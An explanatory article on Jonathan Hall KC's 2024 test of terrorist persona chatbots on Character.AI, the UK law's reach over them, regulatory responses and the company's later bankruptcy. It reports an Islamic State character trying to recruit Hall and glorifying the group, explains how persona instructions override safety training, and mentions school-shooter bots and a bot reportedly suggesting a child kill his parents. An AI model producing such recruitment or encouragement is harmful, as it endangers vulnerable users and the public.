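# Jonathan Hall KC's 2024 experiment with terrorist chatbots on Character.AI

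## What did Hall do on Character.AI, and what did the chatbots say?

On 1 January 2024 the *Daily Telegraph* published an article by Jonathan Hall KC, who at the time reviewed the United Kingdom's terrorism laws. Hall had used Character.AI, a website where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and a chatbot playing an Islamic State leader had tried to recruit him. He concluded that nobody had committed a crime and that the country needed new laws.

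Hall's sixth annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), cites his article "New terror laws needed to tackle rise of the radicalising AI chatbots" as his account of the experiment. The report also has a long annex on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and adds some later reflections on chatbots like those in the experiment. Most of the detail about the conversations comes from news outlets that quoted the article in the days after it appeared.

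### The Independent Reviewer

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a lawyer from outside government who reports to ministers and Parliament on how the terrorism laws work. Hall, a King's Counsel (KC, a senior rank of barrister), took the post in May 2019. Rupert Jones succeeded him in November 2026, according to the reviewer's website.

The law requires an annual review of the Terrorism Act 2000 and part of the Terrorism Act 2006. The work is part-time, and the Home Office pays for it by the day. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *About me* page, the Reviewer has clearance to see secret intelligence and talks to everyone from ministers and police to people the police have stopped or detained.

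The Reviewer has no power to act on the findings. He cannot change a statute, prosecute anyone or order a website to take something down, and Hall told the public on the same page that he could not investigate particular incidents or provide redress for them. A government may ignore his advice, so his influence depends on persuasion, and the page lists newspaper articles, speeches and interviews among the ordinary ways of doing the job. The *Telegraph* article was therefore normal work for a Reviewer and had no legal force. The experiment did not require his security clearance, since anyone with a web browser could have done the same.

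Hall did not always call for new offences. In a paper of 23 November 2023, less than six weeks before the article, he had argued that extending terrorism law in response to that autumn's pro-Palestine marches would be a mistake.

### How a user made a character

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened the site to the public the following year. It offered a huge catalogue of characters, most of them made by other users, including cartoon heroes, dead philosophers, language tutors and imaginary boyfriends, whereas a general assistant such as ChatGPT answers everybody in much the same voice. Each character was a persona chatbot, meaning a chatbot instructed to speak as a particular figure, real or invented. Hall's 2025 report classifies the site as a "chatbot-generation platform".

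Making a character took no programming. The user filled in a form, and someone in a hurry could finish it in minutes.

Users created a character by filling in a form. They gave it a name, usually a picture, and a few words of description for other users to see beside the name. They could also add a longer description of who the character was. The creator wrote a greeting, which the site displayed word for word at the start of every new conversation. More committed users filled in another box with background facts and a few invented exchanges that set the character's vocabulary and temperament. The creator then chose whether to keep the character private, share it by a link or list it for everyone.

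When a user fills in the form to create a gruff Victorian sea captain, the character runs on a large language model that the company has already trained, not on a new AI system. The philosophers and the boyfriends work the same way. The model has learned patterns from a vast quantity of text and, as Hall explains in his annex, it writes by predicting the next word in a series.

When a visitor types a message to the captain (the prompt), the software assembles one long text containing the creator's description and sample dialogue, the conversation so far, and the new prompt, in that order. The model continues that text a word at a time. Because the text is a conversation with a gruff old sailor, the most likely continuation is something such a sailor would say. The captain appears to remember the visitor's earlier messages because they are still in the text.

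A user creates an Islamic State commander in the same way as the captain. The user does not need to know much about the group or write any propaganda. News reports, court judgments and histories online contain this language, and a model trained on such text can produce the group's oaths and grievances from a prompt of about six words.

Character.AI said that it trained its models to favour safe responses, and its terms of service forbade extremism. But safety training conflicts with the instruction to stay in character, in almost every reply if the character is a villain. Hall read the terms as covering only what human users submitted, not what the bots generated, a complaint that Pearson (2024) reported for the Press Association in *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. On that reading, a creator could comply quite easily, because the words "senior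 leader of Islamic State" describe a role without promoting anything, and the promotion comes later, in the model's replies.

In the article, Hall wrote of people "training terrorist chatbots". He used "terrorist chatbot" to mean a chatbot that promotes terrorism, whether its maker was joking or serious. Character.AI's users wrote instructions, often very short ones, for a model that somebody else had trained, so they were not training anything in the technical sense. This division of labour makes it hard to say to whom a character's words should be attributed.

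### "Abu Mohammad al-Adna"

Hall posed as an ordinary member of the public to test the chatbots' responses, according to TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation*. He talked to several characters that seemed to imitate militant and extremist groups, as the BBC reported in *Urgent need for terrorism AI laws, warns think tank*. The one that made headlines was named "Abu Mohammad al-Adna", and its profile described it as a "senior leader of Islamic State".

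The name looks like a shortened form of Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, Islamic State's chief spokesman until his death in Syria in 2016, who had urged sympathisers in the West to carry out attacks at home. If so, whoever made the bot knew at least a little about the group.

DailyAI's *New laws required for AI-related terrorism, says UK government advisor* (2024) reproduced Hall's description of the exchange. Hall wrote that after trying to recruit him, the bot "did not stint in his glorification of Islamic State". It expressed "total dedication and devotion" to the group and said it was willing to lay down its "(virtual) life" for it (the brackets are Hall's). Islamic State is proscribed, or banned, under the Terrorism Act 2000, so a person who sent Hall the same messages would have risked prosecution for inviting support for it.

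Published reports quoted very little of what the al-Adna bot wrote. The BBC attributed the phrase "a senior leader of Islamic State" to the bot, but DailyAI placed it in the bot's profile, which its creator wrote. The only other phrase of the bot's that either outlet quoted is "total dedication and devotion". The rest is Hall's summary. Neither the two outlets nor Pearson quoted anything that Hall typed.

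The missing prompts matter more than the missing replies. Such a character is almost bound by its design to give a recruiting speech when a visitor asks why he should join Islamic State, so the same speech in reply to "good evening" would be more worrying. Hall's phrase, that the bot was "trying to recruit me", fits either case. It would also fit if the appeal to join was in the bot's greeting, which a person would have written word for word before Hall arrived. Running the test again would not settle the matter, because language models of this kind choose among likely words partly at random, so the same prompts can produce different answers.

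Kye Allen, a researcher on extremism and technology, calls the experiment "crude but telling" in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025). That description seems fair. Hall tried a handful of characters and didn't publish how many glorified terrorism and how many refused, so nobody can calculate how often the chatbots did either. But one conversation is enough to show that a character on a popular public website would praise Islamic State to a stranger and invite him to join.

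### The bin Laden bot

Hall also created his own chatbot, "Osama Bin Laden", named after the al-Qaeda leader behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and reported that it had an "unbounded enthusiasm" for terrorism. The BBC described the bot as "quickly deleted", and Allen writes that Hall created it temporarily, which suggests that he deleted it himself and that the company did not detect it.

The bin Laden chatbot's enthusiasm for terrorism is unsurprising, since Hall chose the character. The more useful finding is how little technical skill he needed to make it. Hall, a barrister, counts himself among the "technically ignorant" in his 2025 report, yet he produced a working terrorist chatbot on a mainstream site. His result also means there is no need to assume that a skilled extremist was behind the similar al-Adna chatbot.

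Hall's later account of such bots is more measured than the newspaper version. He writes in the annex that terrorist chatbots are available "off the shelf" and that he had found they would promote terrorism, but that their output depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks. An Osama bin Laden chatbot, for example, will provide a lemon sponge recipe if asked for one. Hall adds that chatbots are "eager to please" and pander to the user's biases.

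This fits how the characters work. The persona determines a character's manner and opinions, the user's prompts determine the subject, and the model continues from both. It also makes the al-Adna conversation harder to interpret, because the press accounts leave out Hall's prompts, which in his own later view would have done much to shape it.

### Why would anyone make one?

In a passage of the article quoted by the BBC, Hall wrote that there was "likely to be some shock value, experimentation, and possibly some satirical aspect" behind the bots he met. He never claimed to have found an Islamic State recruiter at work. The article's warning about future law, however, concerned "malicious or misguided individuals", a phrase that covers sincere extremists as well as bored teenagers.

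These are sensible guesses, but Hall had only a name, a profile and the bot's replies to go on, and none of them identifies the creator or reveals a motive. Allen reads the evidence the same way and thinks al-Adna's creator was being satirical or "edgy" and had no plan to spread jihad.

Some characters are obvious jokes that people are unlikely to mistake for recruitment. Allen tried one on the same site whose username deliberately altered the name of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. When he asked whether it was modelled on the terrorist, it replied that it was a thermal camera from the future, then described exploding into rainbow glitter.

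Al-Adna was different, at least as Hall describes it. If its creator was joking, this wasn't apparent in the conversation, because the model had only the instruction to be an Islamic State leader and followed it without any sign of irony. Unlike a satirist, who writes every line of a mock sermon and can signal the joke to readers, the creator of a persona chatbot writes a few lines and leaves the rest to the model. A chatbot made as a prank can therefore give a lonely visitor the same speech as one made by a real extremist.

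Eighteen months later, Hall was no more critical of the creators. He wrote in the 2025 report that such bots are presented as "fun and satirical", and that he was unaware of anyone designing chatbots for terrorist radicalisation.

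## Why did Hall say the law could not reach the chatbots, and was he right?

Hall argued in the *Telegraph* that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, so the al-Adna bot committed none when it tried to recruit him. Somebody had made the bot and a company was running it, but Hall thought it hard to identify a person legally responsible for words a model had generated. He also considered the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to reduce illegal content, "unsuited" to generative AI. He wanted new laws to hold the creators of terrorist chatbots, and in the worst cases the platforms, responsible for them.

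Hall went through the offences one by one in the annex to his 2025 report. The annex largely supports his newspaper article's reading of the law, though by then he was much less sure that the law needed to change.

In the annex, Hall compares generative AI to a "wicked child", which can do harm but is too young for the law to blame. A prosecutor has to look for a person who is responsible, and there are many candidates because different people gather the training data, build the model, adapt it, host it and type the prompts. Hall uses the term "upstream conduct" for what everyone except the final user does.

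Hall rules out most possible defendants as too remote from any eventual terrorism, including companies that rent out computing power or build general-purpose models with weak safeguards, much as a knife manufacturer would be too remote. He would consider prosecuting people who set out to make a system produce terrorist material, including anyone who uses a site like Character.AI to create a terrorist chatbot. Al-Adna's creator was therefore a suitable person to prosecute in principle, but it was difficult to find an offence that the creator had committed.

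### The user, the creator and the company

The laws that might most obviously apply to the chatbots are what Hall calls the documentary offences, which punish words and images rather than violence. They cover encouraging terrorism, spreading terrorist publications, and supporting a proscribed organisation or displaying support for one.

Hall was the user in this case, and he calls his conversation with al-Adna a closed loop because nobody else saw it. In a closed loop the user commits no documentary offence, whatever he types. Urging a machine to commit terrorism or to support Islamic State is not a crime. The machine's replies reach no other person, so nobody has published, distributed or displayed anything. Hall concludes that terrorism law leaves such conversations "entirely unrestricted" unless the user starts preparing an attack or obtains instructions for one. A user who posted al-Adna's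 speech elsewhere would also lose this protection, since he would have adopted the words as his own.

The creator is a more promising defendant, but Hall finds that each of the offences misses him too.

| Offence | What it punishes | Why it misses the bot's creator |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, Terrorism Act 2006 | Publishing a statement that encourages the public to commit terrorism | The creator is not the publisher of what the bot later writes |
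| Section 2, Terrorism Act 2006 | Spreading a terrorist publication, or running a service that gives access to one | The publication must already exist, and the bot writes something new |
| Section 12, Terrorism Act 2000 | Inviting support for a proscribed organisation, or recklessly expressing support for one | Making a bot is neither an invitation nor an expression of support |
| Section 13, Terrorism Act 2000 | Displaying an image that suggests membership or support of a proscribed organisation | The creator is not the publisher of images that the bot later produces |

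Hall accepts that a person who trained an AI system to invite support for a banned group might be liable as an accessory if prosecutors could prove that somebody used it to make such a statement. The al-Adna bot did produce such a statement, but its creator could not be an accessory because the only person in the conversation was Hall, who had committed no crime.

These reasons are convincing for the words the model generated, but they don't cover the words the creator typed, including the greeting. If al-Adna's greeting was itself an appeal to join Islamic State, section 12 could apply to the creator in the ordinary way, because a person wrote it and made it public. A profile picture of the group's flag would raise a similar question under section 13. Hall's annex doesn't consider this possibility, and the press accounts don't include the greeting, so it is unclear whether al-Adna's creator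 was as safe from prosecution as Hall assumed.

The company supplied a general model and a form for users to fill in, which is well short of inviting support for anybody. It was arguably at fault for doing nothing while users made terrorist characters, since English law sometimes punishes inaction. In a 1982 arson case involving a dropped cigarette, the House of Lords held that a person who creates a danger may have a duty to counteract it. Hall finds no precedent for extending that duty to people whose product helps others to produce speech, such as the seller of a word processor, and thinks it "highly doubtful" that the makers of AI systems have one.

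### A bot with an audience

Hall contrasts the closed loop with a bot that posts on a platform such as X or Telegram. Many people can read those posts, so a court might accept that someone has published the bot's words. But Hall expects the prosecution to fail on the defendant's state of mind. Sections 1 and 2 require that the defendant intended to encourage terrorism or was reckless about doing so, and Hall argues that prosecutors could not show this unless the person prompting the bot could predict its output. He sees much the same problem with section 12. Section 13 is easier to prove because it depends on whether the circumstances arouse reasonable suspicion. His example is a user who tells a bot that he loves Hamas and asks for the group's flag to show his online friends.

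Hall probably overstates the importance of unpredictability, given his own view that the user's prompts largely determine the output. Someone who tells a bot to post an appeal for Islamic State recruits knows roughly what it will write, and a person can be reckless about a risk without knowing the exact words. Unpredictability would be a much stronger defence for a user who asked an innocent question and got an extremist sermon in reply.

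### Encouraging or assisting crime

The Serious Crime Act 2007 punishes acts capable of encouraging or assisting another person's offence, even if nobody goes on to commit it. Section 44 applies where the defendant intended to encourage or assist the offence. Section 45 requires only that he believed the offence would happen and that his act would help. At first sight, these provisions seem well suited to prosecuting someone who releases a recruiting bot.

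A charge of encouragement fails in a closed loop because there has to be an offence for the defendant to encourage. A visitor commits no offence by listening to al-Adna, so on Hall's analysis even a creator who built the bot to radicalise lonely visitors would not have encouraged a terrorism offence.

A bot that posts in public might lead somebody to commit an offence, but the Act mainly covers direct encouragement. It covers indirect encouragement only if the defendant arranged for someone else to do the encouraging, and an engineer whose model a stranger later puts online has not done that. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant had in mind the narrow class of propaganda that is illegal. Section 45 does not apply to encouraging terrorism or spreading terrorist publications, but it does apply to the offences about proscribed organisations, an inconsistency that Hall finds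 hard to explain. He describes the Act as complicated and rarely used, and would like Parliament to replace it with something simpler.

Hall's conclusion about closed loops seems too sweeping for a chatbot built to talk its users into, say, stabbing strangers. A user who began preparing such an attack would commit an offence under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, and the builder would arguably have encouraged that offence on purpose. Hall accepts that existing law covers people who make AI systems to help with attacks, and he calls the law on attack planning adequate. The gap therefore mostly concerns bots that praise terrorism or drum up support for it, which is what al-Adna did, as far as the published accounts show.

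### Making the tool a crime

If Parliament wanted to close the gap, Hall thinks it should create a tools-based offence, which would make it a crime to make or supply a harmful tool, whether or not anyone used it. His model is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament aimed at hacking software. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a program intending that someone will use it for a computer crime, even if the program never leaves their laptop. A similar offence covers fraud tools. For chatbots, prosecutors would not need to link the creator to a particular user or show that the user had done anything illegal.

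A terrorist chatbot is hard to define. Hall considers an offence, closely modelled on section 3A, of making or possessing an AI system intending it to generate statements that encourage terrorism or support a proscribed organisation. He rejects it as too broad for two reasons.

It would catch a satirist, because it depends only on what the bot writes, not on the likely effect on readers. A comedian who built a chatbot of a pompous Islamic State commander to mock the group would intend the bot to make supportive statements.

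It would also catch the makers of general models. In English criminal law, a person who is virtually certain that his actions will have a result may count as intending that result. A company with millions of users can be virtually certain that some of them will get terrorist material out of its model, so it would "intend" this in the legal sense even if it did its best to prevent it.

Hall's narrower version covers only programs designed to produce terrorist statements, and requires that the defendant knew about the design. He considers this more acceptable but foresees "immense difficulties" of proof. Most terrorist propaganda is not illegal under terrorism law, because it stops short of encouraging violence or inviting support for a banned group. A prosecutor would have to show that the designer intended the program to produce the small part that is illegal.

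Hall would instead prefer an offence of making a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He writes that hatred of Jews, Muslims, black people or gay people "probably covers the bases for most terrorist propaganda", and that such an offence should be easier to prove. The defendant would also not be classed as a terrorist offender, a status that brings stricter release rules and years of supervision. His formal recommendation is that the government consider legislating against creating or possessing programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred.

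This is a sensible way around the problem of definition, but it might well not cover Al-Adna, the bot that started the discussion. The new offence would suit a neo-Nazi chatbot much better. Al-Adna praised Islamic State and invited Hall to join, but the published accounts don't show it attacking a racial or religious group, and its creator, who was quite possibly joking, may never have intended it to.

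### Does the country need a new offence?

In a January 2024 article, Hall wrote that new laws were needed. By July 2025 he had concluded that prosecutors could rarely, if ever, use terrorism law against a person who trained or distributed a terrorist chatbot, which was the article's main point. But he knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, and he now saw "little evidence that new laws are needed to address an existing problem".

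Hall gives several arguments against new offences. Terrorists use vans, but nobody thinks van manufacturers need a special terrorism law. People have put vast amounts of extreme material online and very little terrorism has resulted, so a person who helps to generate more is only remotely connected to any harm. Many of the people responsible would be abroad, where British police could not reach them, while researchers in Britain might leave or stop work for fear of a terrorism charge.

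Hall also worries about free expression. Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper near Finsbury Park mosque in 2017, was obsessed with a BBC programme about grooming gangs. The BBC was not liable for the murder, and Hall thinks it is right that broadcasters have no duty to censor themselves in case a viewer turns violent. He is less certain how much protection a chatbot's "purely synthetic ramblings" deserve, but he notes that the same technology helps people who struggle with reading and writing to express themselves.

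He weighs all this against the history of the internet, which changed terrorism years before Parliament reacted. Plenty of isolated people online, many of them children, might be especially vulnerable to a patient, friendly chatbot. Even if nobody ever stood trial, a new offence would make clear to technology companies that terrorist chatbots should not be available to the public. Hall leaves the argument unsettled, describing the law he would want "if new legislation is warranted" and recommending that ministers consider it.

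The government replied on 11 December 2025 in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025). Mahmood, the Home Secretary, accepted that terrorism law was hard to apply to upstream conduct. She agreed to include Hall's recommendation in her department's work on wider AI legislation, but did not promise to create the offence.

### Was the Online Safety Act unsuited?

Hall's complaint about the Online Safety Act was separate, since the Act regulates companies and does not depend on convicting a bot's creator. The Act was also very new when he wrote, having become law on 26 October 2023. Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, expects it to be fully implemented only by mid-2027.

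The Act does mention bots in section 192, which tells companies judging whether a bot's post is illegal to consider the state of mind of the person who "may be assumed to control the bot". Hall objects that the Act never explains what control means. In al-Adna's case, the person in control could be the creator who wrote the persona, the visitor who steered the conversation or the company that ran the model. Draft guidance from Ofcom, which enforces the Act, did little to clarify this because it treated bots as simple devices for posting material that someone had prepared in advance.

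Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), published ten months after the article, explained, however, that the Act covers sites like Character.AI, where users can create chatbots and make them available to others. Anything such a chatbot writes counts as user-generated content. The company must therefore assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to reduce it and give users an easy way to report it. Ofcom can fine companies that fail to comply.

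In his analysis of the criminal law, Hall treats the al-Adna chat as an exchange between one person and a machine, in which nobody publishes anything. Ofcom instead counts two users, the creator and the visitor, and treats the bot's words as content that passes from one to the other.

The two accounts can both be correct, because they address different legal questions, but the gap in the criminal law still weakens the Act. As Hall points out, the Act defines terrorism content by reference to the terrorism offences. If nobody commits an offence when al-Adna praises Islamic State, it is hard to see how the company can classify the speech as illegal. Section 192 might allow it to "with the right assumptions", as Hall puts it, but he suspects that in practice moderators remove terrorist material because it breaks some simpler rule, such as a ban on violent content. The Act was therefore poorly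 suited to what the bots wrote, although it suited Character.AI itself better than the word "unsuited" suggests.

The Act's coverage was also incomplete. A character that its creator keeps private does not fit Ofcom's description, because nobody else can encounter it. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) notes that many standalone chatbots fall outside the Act unless they let users interact with one another, search the internet or produce pornography. A person could therefore ask a general assistant to play an Islamic State leader and get the same speech from a service the Act did not regulate.

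### The power to rewrite the Act

Ministers came to a similar view. Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* on 2 March 2026 that work with Ofcom had shown that the Online Safety Act treats chatbots unevenly. They proposed amending the Crime and Policing Bill, then going through Parliament, to add a section 216A to the Act. The new section would let the government change any provision of the Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit certain serious crimes, including terrorism offences.

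Hall had asked for online safety law to catch up with AI, but his response the next day, *Round 2*, was wary. He understood the attraction of a faster process and did not say that the power was necessarily wrong. But each House would get a single vote on any changes and could not amend them, and MPs might have to rely on briefings from ministers and lobbyists to understand what they were voting on. The power was worded so widely that ministers could in principle use it to create new criminal offences, and Hall suggested an amendment to prevent this.

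He also doubted how much any such rules could achieve, and warned against expecting new laws to solve the internet's problems with "a legislative click of the fingers". A website may ignore the rules, Ofcom may not notice or may choose not to investigate, and even a successful intervention takes time.

RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reported that the Lords voted on 18 March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content. The government preferred to extend regulation, though it was willing to use criminal law against some AI tools. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the legislation that Parliament eventually passed contains new offences aimed at generators of intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Hall had noted in March that the bill's ban on possessing such tools covered only child sexual abuse images,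 and that his own report had considered an equivalent for terrorism and racial hatred.

Section 216A became law on 29 April 2026 as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and came into force the same day. The final text does not expressly rule out new offences, as Hall had asked. It allows ministers to rewrite any provision that mentions a bot, so they could define who controls one. They could also extend the duties on illegal content to chatbots that the Act had missed, and change the Act's definitions as they apply to AI-generated content. That last change might let Ofcom deal with a speech like al-Adna's without waiting for a change in terrorism law.

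The government does not appear to have used the power by early December 2026. It must publish a progress report by 31 December unless it lays draft regulations before Parliament first.

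## How did Character.AI, the press and the experts respond?

Character.AI did not dispute Hall's account in either of its reported statements. According to Pearson, it told the *Telegraph* that its technology was imperfect and still evolving, that its terms of service forbade hate speech and extremism, and that its products should never encourage users to harm others. It told the BBC that safety was a "top priority" and that what Hall described was unfortunate and not the kind of platform it was trying to build. It also said that users could flag characters that broke the rules, and that it would act promptly when they did.

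In October 2022 Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, told the *Washington Post* that a hostage negotiator would want a bot that acted like a terrorist. That is a reasonable use, and it makes a flat ban on terrorist characters harder to justify than the company's statements implied.

### What the terms covered

Character.AI's reply that its terms forbade extremism did not address Hall's complaint that the terms restricted only what human users submitted. The parts of the terms that appeared in the press mostly support his reading. Hall described a ban on submitting content that "promotes terrorism or violent extremism", and Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) quoted almost the same phrase from the terms that December.

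Character.AI's statements also fit Hall's reading of the terms. In its reply to the BBC, the company cited the terms for hate speech and extremism, then gave a separate "simple principle" for AI-generated content, which it would hardly have needed if the terms already covered the bots' replies. After Futurism found characters on the site that imitated school shooters, the company similarly said that the users who created them had violated the terms, according to its response as reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

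Character.AI's "simple principle" covered the bots' replies, but it only stated what the products "should" do. However, press reports printed fragments of the terms, and another clause may have gone further than the one Hall described.

Stricter wording might not have helped much. ConductAtlas, a website that annotates online platforms' rules, notes that Character.AI's later community guidelines do not define the boundary between violent fiction and the promotion of violence or extremism. Moderators have to decide, and al-Adna was a hard case because he was an invented character whose appeal could pass for a real one.

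### Did the company remove the bots?

Character.AI did not mention removing al-Adna in its reported statements, and it is not known to have done so. The bin Laden bot disappeared, but Hall probably deleted it himself.

Later cases suggest that Character.AI usually removed what people complained about and little else. In December 2024 Futurism found a user with more than 20 public characters, nearly all of them young murderers. Five imitated Adam Lanza, who killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. Futurism's reporters flagged three of the five to the company, which deactivated those three but left the other two online and did not suspend the creator.

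The reporters had used an account registered to a 14-year-old. The site's homepage recommended a bot of Eric Harris, one of the Columbine killers, which had had more than 157,000 chats. When the reporters typed that they wanted to kill their classmates, the site did not intervene.

The company defended itself partly by pointing to the site's scale. In March 2025 it told Fortune (2025) that users created hundreds of thousands of characters every day, that it had removed the ones Fortune asked about, and that it was constantly adding to a blocklist of characters. Nobody could read that many profiles by hand, and a list of names would easily miss a slightly altered one such as al-Adna. But Hall had been able to create a character named "Osama Bin Laden", which is about the most obvious name to block. When Futurism searched the site again in 2026, a quick keyword search still found characters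 based on Lanza, Harris and other mass killers.

### How the story spread

The *Independent* and the *Irish Examiner* carried Pearson's report for the Press Association, a news agency. It consists almost entirely of Hall's words and Character.AI's reply. The only outside expert it quotes is Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, whose comments come from an older warning against telling chatbots private things. The Indian news site Firstpost repeated his comments in its own version, and a hurried reader of either report could have thought he was discussing the experiment.

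Several trade titles ran the story in very similar sentences. TechInformed and Silicon UK's *Terrorism Tsar Warns Of AI Chatbot Radicalisation Risk* both quoted Hall as writing that the bot did not stint in "its" glorification of Islamic State. DailyAI's quotation of the same line has "his", as does Allen's article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. TechInformed and Silicon UK probably worked from a shared text, such as a press release, because they are unlikely to have made the same small change independently. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what Hall wrote.

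Brian Sims reported in the trade magazine *Security Matters* that Hall thought the Online Safety Act "laudable", a detail that Pearson and the BBC left out. Hall objected that the Act was written for bots with "pre-scripted responses" under human control, not bots that generate their own.

Another trade report, *AI chatbots posing risks of terrorism incitement* (Williams, 2024), altered Hall's meaning by quoting him as warning about people who persist in "promoting" terrorist chatbots. Pearson quoted the word as "training". Promoting a chatbot might only mean advertising it, whereas Hall was worried about the people who make them.

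The BBC's report, which appeared by 3 January, led with a response to Hall from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism. Its opening lines described Hall as "recruited" by a chatbot (the quotation marks are the BBC's), but it later correctly reported that the bot had tried to recruit him. The BBC also mentioned a government report from October 2023, which warned that generative AI could help violent groups gather knowledge for attacks, including chemical and biological ones. Hall had tested a different danger, since al-Adna promoted a cause to him but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't give him instructions for an attack.

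The largest exaggeration was in the headline of Firstpost's *UK terror law watchdog calls for law to prevent 'untouchable' AI chatbots* (2024), which also described the bots as "trying to entice youth to join ISIS". The article itself does not mention young people, and the only person al-Adna is known to have approached was Hall, a senior barrister who was looking for extremists.

### What the experts thought

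ISD agreed with Hall that there was a "clear need for legislation to keep up" with online terrorism. It considered the Online Safety Act mainly a law for social media platforms, and it warned that extremists tend to adopt new technology early. It said the government should urgently consider AI-specific legislation if AI companies could not show that they had invested enough in making their products safe. ISD also said its own monitoring showed that extremist organisations were making "relatively limited" use of generative AI.

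The coverage soon dropped ISD's condition. The BBC's first sentence reports ISD as saying that the country should "urgently consider" new laws, with no "if", although the full quotation appears lower down. In Computing's *Think tank urges new terrorism laws to combat AI-driven radicalisation*, ISD wanted the government to "urgently enact" them against a "growing threat" of AI recruitment by terrorist organisations, but Hall had found no such recruitment.

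ISD's *Generative AI advances shows clear need for laws to keep up* (2024), a summary of the BBC story on its website, was also a little imprecise. It said the experiment had revealed chatbots "attempting to recruit individuals online", but Hall had reported one chatbot attempting to recruit one individual.

Gareth Mott, a research fellow in the cyber team at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, was more sceptical. In an interview for The Naked Scientists' *AI chatbots found to endorse terrorism*, he accepted that chatbots were another tool people might use to radicalise themselves and that there had been reports of this, but he doubted that many people would do so. He argued that a language model tends to give users what they want, so a determined enough person will probably get extremist material from one, and that this reveals more about the person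 than about the system. Without the chatbot, the same person might have turned to pamphlets, books or like-minded friends, as people did before social networks. Mott therefore thought the criminal law should focus on the user who asks for the material.

Mott's argument works better for general assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which he had in mind. Their guardrails are meant to refuse extremist requests, so a user has to work to get around them, and that effort is some evidence of what the user wants. On Character.AI, someone else had already set up the Islamic State leader chatbot, so a visitor could start talking to it out of curiosity, without any determination to be radicalised.

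Mott's proposal could also change the law more than Hall's. The law already covers a user who obtains instructions for an attack. If Mott meant to include anyone who asks a bot to praise Islamic State, Parliament would have to criminalise a private conversation with a machine, which Hall's article did not ask for. Depending on what Hall typed, that offence could have applied to his own experiment.

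The other people the trade press quoted worked for technology businesses and said little about terrorism. Williams quoted Suid Adeyanju, chief executive of the security firm RiverSafe, who warned that the tools could help hackers to cultivate "the next generation of cyber criminals". She also quoted Josh Boer, a director of the technology consultancy VeUP, who wanted more funding for British technology companies and more young people with digital skills. Neither addressed who is responsible for a chatbot's words, and both worked for firms that stood to gain from concern about security or from spending on technology, so their comments shouldn't count as independent support for Hall.

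### The politicians' replies

The Home Office told the BBC that it was alert to the "significant national security and public safety risks" of AI. It promised to do all it could to protect the public by working across government and with technology companies and other countries. The BBC did not report any Home Office view on whether Hall was right about the law, or any promise of legislation.

The Labour Party, then in opposition, had announced a more specific plan to criminalise training AI to incite violence or radicalise vulnerable people. This was quite close to what Hall wanted. Labour won power six months later, but by December 2025 its Home Secretary was promising only to include Hall's recommendation in wider work on AI legislation.

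### What became of Character.AI

Google hired both of Character.AI's founders and dozens of its staff in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. The company's serious troubles began that autumn and concerned children rather than terrorism. In October 2024, a lawsuit in Florida accused the company of causing the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming an intense attachment to one of its characters. Two families in Texas sued in December. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that a bot had suggested to a young user that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

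In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It called the steps "extraordinary" and more conservative than its competitors', according to Giella's *Newsweek* article *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The published accounts of the decision point to child safety, and there is no sign that Hall's article influenced it. The ban would also have kept children who gave their real age from chatting to a character like al-Adna, but that seems to have been a side effect. Adults could still talk to whatever extremist characters remained, and Allen had found one named after the Christchurch attacker that year.

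Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which cites the court filings, reports that a coalition of state attorneys general intervened two days later and told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues".

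The main dispute was over users' conversations. By late November, according to Giella, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia were opposing the sale of user data. They said the sale would include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. They argued that the proposed terms would not require a buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests. The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to examine the sale's effect on privacy.

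The data also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. Character.AI could therefore see inside Hall's closed loop, although the public could not. It stored such conversations and had evidently assessed some of the people taking part, so it was in a better position than the police or Parliament to notice what a bot like al-Adna was writing.

On 2 December 2026, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, backed by a New York investment firm, had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million for the website, the apps and the AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology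 and for certain legal claims.

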